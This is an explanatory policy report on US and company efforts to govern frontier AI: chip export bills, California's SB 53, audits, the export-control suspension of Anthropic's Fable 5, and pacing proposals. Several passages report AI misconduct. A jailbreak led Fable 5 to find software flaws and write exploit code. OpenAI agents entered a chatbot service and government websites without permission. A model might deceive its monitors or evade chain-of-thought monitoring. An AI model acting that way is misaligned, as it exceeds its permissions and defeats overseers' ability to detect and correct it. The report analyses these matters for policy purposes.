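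Congress is closest to passing new limits on AI chip sales to China. Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that on 3 December Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to add three chip bills to the annual defence bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century, so the three chip bills are likely to become law.

Rules for AI developers themselves have stalled. By September, 11 bills from a bipartisan package had cleared the House Science Committee, but none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package's bill on catastrophic risk, the FRONTIER Act, went to the Energy and Commerce Committee. Republican Jay Obernolte, who wrote the bill with Democrat Lori Trahan, hoped for a hearing in November. Lau and colleagues report that by the end of that month Trahan was rewriting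 the bill and might go ahead without him. A new version will have a better chance after January, when Democrats control both chambers, but Trump could still veto it.

The measures that have got furthest in the United States deal with either disclosure by developers or competition with China. A politician can support both kinds without seeming to oppose AI. Public demand does not explain why some measures pass and others stall. In an Annenberg survey cited in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026), 65% of Americans and 53% of Republicans said the government had done too little to regulate AI.

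### A model that never leaves the company

How much these measures reduce the risk of AI catastrophe depends on which models they cover. Suppose an American company, Acme, earns $2 billion a year from its existing products. It trains a new model with 5 × 10²⁶ operations that turns out to be better at AI research than Acme's own engineers. Acme uses the model only internally, to design a more capable successor. Recursive self-improvement could then begin without the public knowing that the model exists.

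Most of the measures would barely touch Acme:

| Measure | Before training | During training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing while the use stays purely internal |
| California's SB 53 | Acme must publish a safety framework | Acme must follow its framework | Acme must send a state office risk summaries and reports of some incidents |
| FRONTIER Act (proposed) | Acme must plan how to manage severe risks | Disclosure and audits if AI systems help to build the model | Incident reports and outside review |
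| Executive Order 14409 | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory | Nothing compulsory |
| Export-control order | Nothing | Officials could bar Acme's foreign staff from the model | Officials could bar Acme's foreign staff from the model |
| Chip controls | Nothing, since Acme uses its chips at home | Nothing | Nothing |

The European exemption comes from the AI Act's recitals, the explanatory text before its articles. They exclude a model that its maker uses for purely internal processes, as long as those processes are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. If Acme later sold the successor in Europe, the Commission could examine it, but the risky work would already be over.

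### Disclosure

SB 53 is the only law in the table that is in force and clearly covers internal use. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines a frontier model as one that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train, and a large frontier developer as one with revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Acme meets both conditions, so its safety framework must explain how it decides that a model could pose a catastrophic risk, what it does about that risk, how it protects the model from theft, and how it manages the dangers of internal use, including the danger that a model gets around the people overseeing it.

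The Act requires a developer to comply with whatever framework it has published, but does not set a minimum level of caution. If Acme had promised to stop using any model that evaded its monitoring, breaking that promise would violate SB 53, and the state's attorney general could seek a penalty of up to $1 million, which is 0.05% of Acme's annual revenue. If Acme had written a vaguer framework, the same conduct might not be a violation.

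The public would learn little about the new model. SB 53 requires developers to publish a transparency report when they deploy a model, which it defines as making the model available to a third party. Acme would have to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it had made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it chose. The office must keep the summaries confidential and has no power to order Acme to stop. If the model could design a better successor within weeks, even an alarming summary might arrive too late.

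Disclosure is more useful for models that a company releases. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) points out that California makes companies publish their reports, whereas the EU has them report to regulators. Outside researchers can check a public report for mistakes, and customers can compare companies' precautions. A regulator can demand details that would be unsafe to publish, such as how a model might help someone make a weapon, and the European Commission can act on what it learns.

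In Acme's case, a timely warning would most likely come from an employee. SB 53 bars developers from punishing certain employees for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or a manager with the power to investigate that the developer's activities pose a specific and substantial danger to public health or safety. The California Governor's Office (2025) presents this protection as one of the law's main achievements. But it does not cover employees who go to a newspaper, and SB 53 does not let the attorney general switch the model off.

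The law also defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve a model that gives expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, commits a serious crime such as a cyberattack without human supervision, or escapes its developer's control. The threshold is far below mass death, which is useful because the law then covers smaller disasters that might precede a larger one. But the definition may miss a gradual loss of control, in which people hand over decision after decision to AI systems and no single incident causes the harm.

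### Incident reporting

Accident reports help if they reach someone who can prevent the next accident. Under SB 53, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or warn a suitable authority within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. According to the California Legislature's analysis, from 2027 the office must publish an annual report on the incidents without identifying the companies. Other developers could use it to check whether their own models have the same fault, although an annual report is too slow for urgent repairs.

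SB 53 counts four kinds of event as incidents. The first two are theft of or tampering with a model, and loss of control over a model, if either leads to death or injury. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk that materialises. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to subvert controls or monitoring, outside a test meant to provoke such behaviour, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

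Nobody reported deaths or injuries from the Hugging Face breach in July, so OpenAI would probably have had to report it only if its agents had also deceived the company in the way the fourth category describes. By contrast, the voluntary code of practice that accompanies Europe's AI Act gives companies that sign it five days to report a model's involvement in a serious cybersecurity breach, whether or not anyone was hurt.

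The fourth category fits Acme best, because a model that wanted to influence its successor might begin by deceiving the engineers who monitor it. If Acme noticed the deception, it would file a report within 15 days, but successful deception would go unreported. Incident reporting works well in aviation partly because crashes are obvious and investigators can study the wreckage. With AI, it depends on the developer's monitoring being good enough to find the problem.

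### Outside audits and government tests

An audit could reveal danger that Acme had missed or chosen not to disclose. SB 813 creates independent verification organisations. California will require them to have suitable expertise and to be independent of the companies they assess. CIO Dive reports that Newsom signed the bill together with AB 1405, which sets up a public register of AI auditors. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee describes the new organisations as "super-auditors" that can judge whether a model goes beyond minimum legal requirements. Companies can ignore the system, as Acme presumably would, but technology trade associations still opposed SB 813. AI safety groups supported it.

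The FRONTIER Act would make such reviews compulsory for companies that train frontier models. According to Fathom (2026), a non-profit that campaigns for independent verification and sponsored SB 813, the federal government would license competing verifiers to judge whether a company had adequately reduced catastrophic risk. The government could revoke the licence of any verifier whose work proved unreliable.

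Competition between verifiers could improve their methods, but it could also reward the most lenient if developers choose and pay their own. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict of interest before the 2008 financial crisis, when banks paid them to rate the securities the banks were selling. The threat of losing a licence is a partial remedy, but a verifier's leniency may become obvious only after an accident. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways of making companies fix weaknesses early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent".

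Trahan's new version comes closer to covering Acme's situation. Lau and colleagues report that it would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, so auditors could examine Acme while its model was still working on its successor. The audits would reduce the risk only if the auditors had access to Acme's internal systems and tests that the model could not recognise and manipulate, and if someone had the authority to act on a bad result.

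The federal government already tests some models under Executive Order 14409. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), the order's text, directs agencies to develop a classified test of a model's skill at cyberattack and cyber defence. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government up to 30 days with such a model before releasing it to other trusted partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure. If the model finds a flaw in power grid software, the operators have some time to repair it before attackers can use the model too.

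According to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), some officials tried to make the scheme mandatory, but Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks secured a voluntary framework and a shorter testing period. Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that an earlier draft had set the period at 90 days. The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises mandatory licensing or approval. This does not stop Congress from creating a licensing system, and Linklaters' *New U.S. AI Executive Order Favors Tech Innovation While Prioritizing Security* notes that presidents can easily revise or repeal an executive order.

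The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that major developers could decline to take part, the government could define covered models too narrowly, or 30 days could be too short to find the danger. It also notes that federal policy has shifted from making AI follow human values towards protecting AI and computer networks from attack. The order's tests cover neither biological weapons nor loss of control. Acme could avoid the tests entirely, because the 30 days are tied to a release and Acme does not plan one.

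Voluntary access can also end. ITPro's *Why the US imposed export controls on Anthropic’s Fable and Mythos models* includes a report that Anthropic withheld a later model, Mythos 5.1, from Britain's AI Security Institute. The institute had not previously missed the pre-release evaluations of an Anthropic model.

### Switching off Fable 5

Testing is more useful if someone can act when a model fails. The European Commission has that power over models on the EU market. The United States has no statute designed for this, but in June 2026 a government order led to one of the world's most capable models being switched off within hours.

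Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards so that the public could use it, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went to a small number of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they used prompts to get Fable 5 to identify weaknesses in software and, in one case, to write code showing how an attacker could use one.

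Their findings reached the government. At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter barring all foreign nationals from both models, including those who live in the United States or work for Anthropic. Anthropic complained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Because the company could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it disabled both models for everyone. A US official confirmed that the letter came from the Commerce Department, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

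The government has not published the letter or its legal basis. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department most likely relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it privately tell a company that it needs a licence for an export that might contribute to weapons of mass destruction. The department had often sent such letters to companies selling chips to China. Export law also treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology inside the United States as an export, which would explain how the letter could cover Anthropic's own staff. Just Security calls the letter's breadth unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls it the first known use of export controls of this kind.

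The ban lasted 18 days. On 26 June the government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. The company says the classifier blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases but also blocks harmless coding requests more often. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to future models.

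The episode shows that officials can act quickly against a known model from an American company without waiting for a new law or a court. Persuasion had not been enough. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) cites a Politico report that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had resisted requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily.

Only ten days after Trump signed an order disclaiming mandatory approval of new models, his administration withdrew a commercial AI model without publishing its reasons because it saw a threat to national security. If anyone had proposed a law allowing this, many Republicans would probably have called it extreme. This complicates the usual picture of the Overton window in Washington, because the policies politicians oppose in general can be a poor guide to what they will do in a particular case.

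It is much less clear whether the government chose the right model to stop. Anthropic says that several weaker models found the same software weaknesses, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an attack. These claims come from the company that lost access to its customers, and the government has published no detailed account to compare them with. Because Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon over surveillance and autonomous weapons, some people suspected that officials had singled it out. But the government also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026).

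The precedent is of limited use against Acme. The letter prohibited access by foreigners, and Americans lost access only because Anthropic could not tell the two groups apart. Acme knows its employees' nationalities, so a similar letter would force it to take only the foreign engineers off the project. That could slow the work considerably, but American engineers could continue. The Commerce Department would also have to find out about the model before it could send a letter.

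The government also could not rely on such a letter if copies of a model were already on other people's computers. Some companies publish their models for anyone to download, and the developer cannot take those copies back. A court might reject the order as well. Anthropic obeyed and then negotiated, so no judge ruled on whether the Commerce Department may use export law this way.

A statute could address some of these problems by specifying what evidence officials need, how a company can appeal and whether the power covers internal use. Anthropic said at the time that the government should be able to block unsafe releases through a transparent process set by law. Lau and colleagues report that the Leadership Now Project, a group of business leaders, wants the government to have authority to halt the deployment of catastrophically risky models. Authority over deployment alone would not stop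 Acme from running its model internally.

### Chip controls

The bills in the defence package work much earlier, by limiting the chips available for training. The AI OVERWATCH Act would stop companies from selling chips as capable as Nvidia's Blackwell line to China. Eastland reports that the ban would last at least 18 months, but Lau and colleagues describe an updated version as permanent. The Chip Security Act would require exported chips to have a location tracker or another way to show where they are. The MATCH Act would further restrict sales of chipmaking machines, first through negotiation with allies such as the Netherlands and Japan and then, if necessary, by applying American rules to foreign companies.

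Senator Jim Banks got an earlier measure into the Senate's 2025 defence bill, but Nvidia and the White House had it removed. In July 2026 he added the AI OVERWATCH Act to the Senate's bill, according to WBIW's *Sen. Banks secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026).

Licensing records that a House committee chairman released in November showed that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, including 75,000 for Alibaba, though none had shipped by then. If each chip performed 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, Alibaba's share could reach SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in about 39 days, and all 880,000 chips working together could reach it in just over three days.

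Chip controls are the one measure here that could stop a Chinese counterpart of Acme before training begins. The Commerce Department would learn of a planned sale from the licence application and could refuse it. The company might try to rent chips abroad instead, but Kasanmascheff reports in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* that a rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for certain shipments to data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. Tracking would make smuggling harder, but it can't affect chips already in China or those made by Chinese companies.

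The controls do nothing about an American Acme. They reduce the overall danger if American developers use any lead they gain to work on safety. If those developers keep working as fast as they can, the controls mainly change which country's companies are likely to build superintelligence first. That would do little to reassure people who expect any country that builds such a system to lose control of it.

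### Weakness, small firms and China

Critics who find these laws too weak have a good argument in Acme's case. Acme could train its model in the United States without telling anyone, and California would receive only summaries, on a schedule that Acme largely controls. The legislature concedes in SB 53's findings that safety will depend in part on developers "taking due care".

Defenders of such laws reply that stronger ones need the same foundations. A state cannot order a company to stop a dangerous internal project without a legal definition of the danger, an office to receive reports and auditors who know how to test a model. SB 53 and SB 813 begin to create all three, and Trahan could add a duty to disclose recursive self-improvement because earlier laws had already settled much of the rest. This argument seems right, but the preparations reduce the risk only if someone later adds the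 power to act, and the existing laws set no deadline for that.

The burden on smaller firms is a weaker objection to the laws now in force. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second per chip, a firm renting 100 chips would need about 79 years to train a model above SB 53's threshold. A small company that adapts somebody else's large model is not a frontier developer either, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. The FRONTIER Act would vary its requirements with a developer's size. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) quotes Scott Franklin, one of the bill's Republican sponsors, as saying it focuses on only a "handful of companies".

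Exempting firms with little revenue from the stricter rules leaves a gap. A laboratory could raise billions from investors, sell nothing and train a frontier model entirely for its own research. Because its revenue would be under $500 million, it would not have to publish a safety framework or send California any summaries about internal use. It would still have to report critical incidents, and some of its employees would be protected if they warned the authorities. Acme comes under the stricter rules only because it also has a successful business. A threshold based on how much a firm spends on computing power would close this gap without affecting ordinary start-ups.

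Companies of all sizes have a better reason to worry about conflicting state laws. The draft that the FRONTIER Act came from would have overridden state laws on the development of AI models for three years. Hendrix reports that two technology trade groups supported the draft, while Public Citizen and the AFL-CIO criticised the override. Trahan's new outline would let states keep laws at least as strict as the federal one, so a developer might still have to follow several sets of rules.

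Disclosure laws are unlikely to make the United States lose its lead over China. SB 53 lets companies meet the transparency requirement with the model descriptions that most of them already publish, so it takes little time from research but probably also changes little about what they do. Competition with China is a stronger objection to chip controls. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026), Todd Tiahrt, a former Republican congressman, argues that Congress should leave them out of the defence bill to protect the American chip industry. Some companies would lose business, since ASML, the Dutch manufacturer of chip-making machines, expects about 20% of its 2026 revenue to come from China. Nvidia has less to lose because it already tells investors to expect no revenue there.

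Supporters of the controls answer that chip sales to China would help Chinese developers train rival models. That is a reasonable argument for restricting chips, but it does not support stopping an American model. In Anthropic's tests, the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same software weaknesses as Fable 5. The June order therefore removed an American product while the ability to find those weaknesses remained available from China.

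## Voluntary slowing by AI companies

American law leaves a company like Acme largely free to use a dangerous model internally, so for now the companies decide how fast to develop AI. In 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic both said the industry should slow down. They mostly asked for pacing, which means deliberately slowing AI progress so that safety work can keep up, rather than a pause, which would temporarily stop development beyond a stated level.

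### Why a company may not slow down alone

Suppose Acme has one rival, Zenith, and each must choose whether to slow down or race. The table scores each outcome in points, which combine profit, influence over the technology and the risk of catastrophe. Acme's score comes first.

| | Zenith slows | Zenith races |
|---|---|---|
| **Acme slows** | 6, 6 | 1, 8 |
| **Acme races** | 8, 1 | 3, 3 |

If Zenith slows, Acme gets 6 points by slowing and 8 by racing. If Zenith races, Acme gets 1 by slowing and 3 by racing. Acme should therefore race whatever Zenith does, and Zenith reasons the same way. Both race and get 3 points each, although each would get 6 if both slowed. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

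Now suppose the leaders of both companies come to believe that a race could easily end with humans losing control of AI. The winner might not enjoy its prize for long, so every outcome in which either company races is worth less than before.

| | Zenith slows | Zenith races |
|---|---|---|
| **Acme slows** | 6, 6 | 0, 4 |
| **Acme races** | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

Acme should still race if Zenith races, since 2 is better than 0. But if Zenith slows, Acme now prefers to slow too. This game is called a stag hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, though any one of them can leave to catch a hare. *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore and Tang, 2026) argues that the AI race is a stag hunt both among the American companies and between Washington and Beijing.

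Even in a stag hunt, distrust can make both companies race. If Acme thinks Zenith will slow with probability *p*, Acme expects 6*p* points from slowing and 4*p* + 2(1 − *p*) from racing. Slowing is better only if *p* is above one half. If *p* is 40%, Acme expects 2.4 points from slowing and 2.8 from racing, so it races, even though it would prefer that both companies slow.

People who disagree about the danger will disagree about which table is right. Anyone who shares Trump's view that whoever wins superintelligence wins will assign a high payoff to racing alone. In both tables, Acme gains when Zenith slows, whatever Acme does itself, so Acme has a reason to call for a joint slowdown even if it intends to race. Company heads' calls for restraint therefore don't show which table is right.

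### What verification changes

Suppose inspectors whom Acme trusts report that Zenith has slowed, and Acme raises its estimate of the probability that Zenith is slowing from 40% to 90%. In the stag hunt, slowing is now worth 5.4 points and racing 3.8, so Acme slows too. In the prisoner's dilemma, Acme still races after the same report, because racing is worth 7.5 points and slowing 5.5.

In the prisoner's dilemma, someone has to penalise racing to make Acme slow down. A fine worth 3 points would cut Acme's reward for racing from 8 to 5 if Zenith slowed down and from 3 to 0 if Zenith raced too, so Acme would do better by slowing down in either case. A government would still need inspectors to find out which companies to fine.

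Trust becomes harder as the number of rivals grows. Suppose that one company racing is enough to ruin the slowdown, and that each of Acme's five rivals has an independent 90% chance of slowing. The chance that all five slow is 59%, which is just high enough for Acme to join them. With seven rivals, the chance falls to 48%, which is too low, so Acme races.

The main form of verification companies have offered is the embedded evaluator, an outside expert who works inside a company with access similar to an employee's. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, promised this on 12 September 2026, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, did the same within hours. A review by METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, suggests what such access can reveal. Anthropic let METR's researchers examine internal data and interview staff. The researchers estimated that the company was improving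 its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an AP report. A rival could hardly have worked out this rate of improvement from Anthropic's products.

It is less clear that a rival would trust the evaluators. Landemore and Tang point out that the company itself brings in the evaluators and sets the limits they judge it against, which will not reassure a competitor, let alone a foreign government. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who supports the idea, writes in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, partly to protect their intellectual property. An evaluator who cannot see everything might miss the project that a rival is worried about.

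### From Anthropic's old pledge to OpenAI's pause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, used to include a pledge to stop development if its safeguards were inadequate, even if no other company paused. A new version dropped that pledge in February 2026. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. That is a sensible choice for a company in the second table that expects its rivals to race, but it makes a pause least likely when the race is closest and companies are most tempted to cut corners.

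By the summer, pressure to slow down was coming from inside the companies. An open letter, "Pacing the Frontier," appeared in July, and by September more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies had called on the US government to support an international slowdown.

Amodei took up the phrase in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer and that companies must improve their models more slowly, though "progress will still seem fast". He proposed embedded evaluators, joint control of the pace by industry and democratic governments, and coordination with China while keeping export controls. Elon Musk, whose company also builds frontier models, replied "Dario is right" without committing to anything. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also expressed support.

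OpenAI says in *People must remain in control of the future* that it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models later that month to improve safety and security, "at a real competitive cost" that it does not quantify. Infocom, a Greek outlet relaying a TechCrunch report, connects the pause with several security incidents. In one, an AI agent got access to a public chatbot service during a training task and users' images leaked. In others, agents entered government websites without permission. TechCrunch asked OpenAI whether the pause was still in force in late November.

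The pause shows that a leading company can stop its most valuable work without a law or an agreement. But OpenAI had an urgent practical reason to stop, because it had just lost control of some of its agents. The pause is weaker evidence that the company would stop a well-behaved model out of concern that its successor might be dangerous. OpenAI complains that it makes such decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards, which is the problem Acme faces in the stag hunt.

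### OpenAI's proposed limits

Companies that want to slow down together have to agree on what they are slowing. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed perplexity as a common measure on 22 November in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and better models have lower perplexity. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If a model gives the token that actually comes next a probability of 1/2 on one occasion and 1/8 on another, the geometric mean is the square root of 1/2 × 1/8, or 1/4. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which is the same uncertainty as a choice between four equally likely options.

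OpenAI tracks the logarithm of perplexity on text held out of the training data. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* gives the scores Pachocki published. The middle column below converts them into the typical (geometric mean) probability the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms, which researchers normally use.

| Score | Typical probability | Ability that OpenAI associates with it |
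|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 40% | Useful step-by-step reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Above 45% | "Transformative" skill in cybersecurity and mathematics |
| About 0.76 | 47% | Answers to long-standing mathematical questions |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Unknown |

Pachocki says it was not obvious beforehand that these abilities would appear at these scores. He expects more surprises between 0.68 and 0.70 and admits that OpenAI may not be testing for them. He also thinks AI could help produce a rapid series of fundamental advances in training as soon as 2027, faster than monitoring can improve.

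He therefore wants developers to agree not to cross a limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, until they reach a specific milestone in monitoring. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring. Companies now watch for bad behaviour partly through this method, which involves reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers or acts. Further limits would follow, each with its own conditions.

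Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, extended the idea on 30 November in *People must remain in control of the future*. They want to limit how much more intelligent than people superintelligence may become, even if it is perfectly aligned, because people might be unable to control something far beyond their understanding. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve. They also want developers to show they have sufficient safeguards before passing each capability threshold. They say OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control.

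OpenAI has not proposed a number for the first limit. Pachocki's essay does not specify the milestone, how anyone would measure it or who would verify it, according to Reuters, as cited in International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). The statement by Altman and Brockman also leaves open who would enforce the limits and what governments would do. Altman called it "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI's 2023 plans had a similar gap. In *Governance of superintelligence*, OpenAI wanted people around the world to decide democratically on the bounds for AI systems but did not yet know how to design a process for this.

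Perplexity has an advantage over training compute, the measure that current laws use. Companies keep finding ways to train a better model with the same number of calculations, and the perplexity score reflects this progress while a compute threshold misses it. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) quotes a METR employee who prefers perplexity to compute alone for this reason but doubts that it is exactly the right measure.

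Pachocki himself lists several faults, and Mint's *Explained* repeats his list. Companies test their models on different texts, so their scores are hard to compare. They may also divide text into tokens differently. A model that treats "unbelievable" as one token has a harder prediction to make than one that predicts it in three pieces, because after "un" and "believ" the ending is almost certain. The second model would have a better score per token even if both predicted the whole word equally well.

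A more serious fault is that perplexity covers only pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. Letting a model reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity. A company could therefore stop pretraining just short of the limit and keep making the model more dangerous by other means.

Low scores are also hard to interpret. No model can reach zero, because some text, such as a stranger's phone number, is impossible to predict, and nobody knows how low the score can go. Pachocki expects small improvements to bring larger jumps in intelligence as models approach the lowest possible score. If he is right, a regulator's choice between 0.70 and 0.68 could matter a great deal, but the regulator would have little basis for making it.

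draganover (2026), in *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability*, collects evidence that models with lower perplexity can do more without writing out their reasoning. They are then harder to monitor by reading it. This supports Pachocki's plan to make further progress depend on better monitoring. But draganover adds that changes to a model's architecture can increase this hidden ability further, so a limit on perplexity alone would not keep models easy to monitor. If companies start competing for the best published score, the measure could even speed up the change it is supposed to control.

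The published figures come from OpenAI's own code, and outsiders cannot check them. Anthropic has also released perplexity scores, according to draganover. For now, each company has to trust the other's numbers.

### Anthropic's delay and the 14-day wait

In November, Anthropic took the more concrete step of postponing the start of pretraining for its next model from that month to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to protect the model's weights (the numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that small-scale research and development continued. The company has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, is moving over 100 more, and now requires its most sensitive models to run on tightly restricted computers. It will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by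 January, but it has not published a test for whether it should be satisfied.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks would use up nearly half of a three-month lead over an American rival, and between an eighth and a quarter of a 6-to-12-month lead over a Chinese one.

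The delay looks smaller beside METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed. At that rate, Anthropic could have stopped all its work for six weeks and still made about 92 weeks of progress, at the old pace, in a 52-week year. The delay affected only one stage of one model. Anthropic was stricter about releases. The Bulgarian article *Страх от загуба на контрол* notes that it had released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 earlier in November. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that it has paused the general release of further frontier models until it is better at detecting misuse.

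Anthropic is also testing a waiting period aimed at recursive self-improvement. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, nobody at the company may use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. During that time, researchers can study what the model does, and staff may use it for safety and security research once they have checked that it is safe to use internally.

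A rule requiring a wait between generations of AI has little effect while people do most of the development work, but would have a large effect if AI did most of it. If a new generation takes 120 days to build, a 14-day wait lengthens the cycle by about 12%. If AI cuts the building time to 10 days, a company could produce 36 generations a year without a wait, 15 with a 14-day wait and four with a 90-day wait.

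Anthropic could weaken the rule without breaking it. Safety research can make models more capable as well as safer. Training models on human ratings, for example, began partly as safety research and then helped make ChatGPT a useful product. Anthropic could also make many small improvements and decide that none of them counts as advancing the frontier, and no one else checks whether it keeps the rule.

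### Amodei's proposed law

Amodei does not think that voluntary steps are enough. He had already asked in June for compulsory tests for risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reported. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he set out "an early outline" of a federal law for companies at or near the frontier, with five elements:

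1. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it and before using it internally, as well as before releasing it, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or outside bodies that they license would test and audit models. If a model posed an unacceptable risk, the authorities could block its training, internal use or release.
3. Every company would admit independent evaluators with access similar to an employee's.
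4. Companies would wait about 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve the next one, and a qualified agency could extend the wait.
5. Models that reached certain levels of capability would have to meet matching standards of safety and security, or the authorities could stop their training or deployment.

Such a law would cover Acme's secret model, which most current rules do not. Acme would have to assess the model before training it, an evaluator could learn that it existed, and the authorities could forbid its use. Even if they allowed it, Acme would have to wait two or three months before using the model to design a successor. The law would also bind Zenith, so Acme's directors would no longer have to fear that slowing down would give their rival the lead.

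Amodei wants states to remain free to go further in most areas and companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they have obeyed the law. To slow Chinese developers, he supports the three chip bills in the defence package.

The outline leaves the hardest choices to Congress, which would have to decide how large an improvement triggers the wait, what capability levels count, what risk is unacceptable and which agency can judge. Mowshowitz approves of most of the plan but doubts that the risk assessments would have any force. He notes that Anthropic wrote one framework to comply with SB 53 and kept its own policy alongside it, which suggests to him that a company might write one set of documents for the regulator and work from another. By contrast, Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, objects that Amodei writes at length about making AI safe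 but says nothing about restraining the officials who could switch it off, according to Freedom Bunker.

Supporters of a ban think the outline asks for too little. Greg Casar, who sponsors the House bill against superintelligence, replied: "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better." Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026) describes the outline as more detailed and more explicit about limits than proposals from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI. Amodei rejects a pause as "both infeasible and undesirable" because authoritarian states might build AI first, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Mowshowitz finds no explanation of why Amodei is confident about safety or expects to notice if he is wrong.

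### Money, rivals and antitrust law

Anthropic sold shares to the public on 19 November and raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record. Eleven days later its chief executive announced the delay in an essay, and the shares rose 15.9% in a day. Investors evidently did not see the delay as a serious loss, but they may have been reacting to other news in the essay. It also said that Claude was helping Anthropic replace outside software with its own, and shares in software companies such as Salesforce and Adobe fell.

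Amodei acknowledges that a reputation for caution also brings business benefits. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and says those companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He calls this a "race to the top". It gives Anthropic a commercial reason to adopt precautions that recruits and customers notice and that rivals can copy, but much less reason to give up the lead, since Amodei also says the method works best for the leading company.

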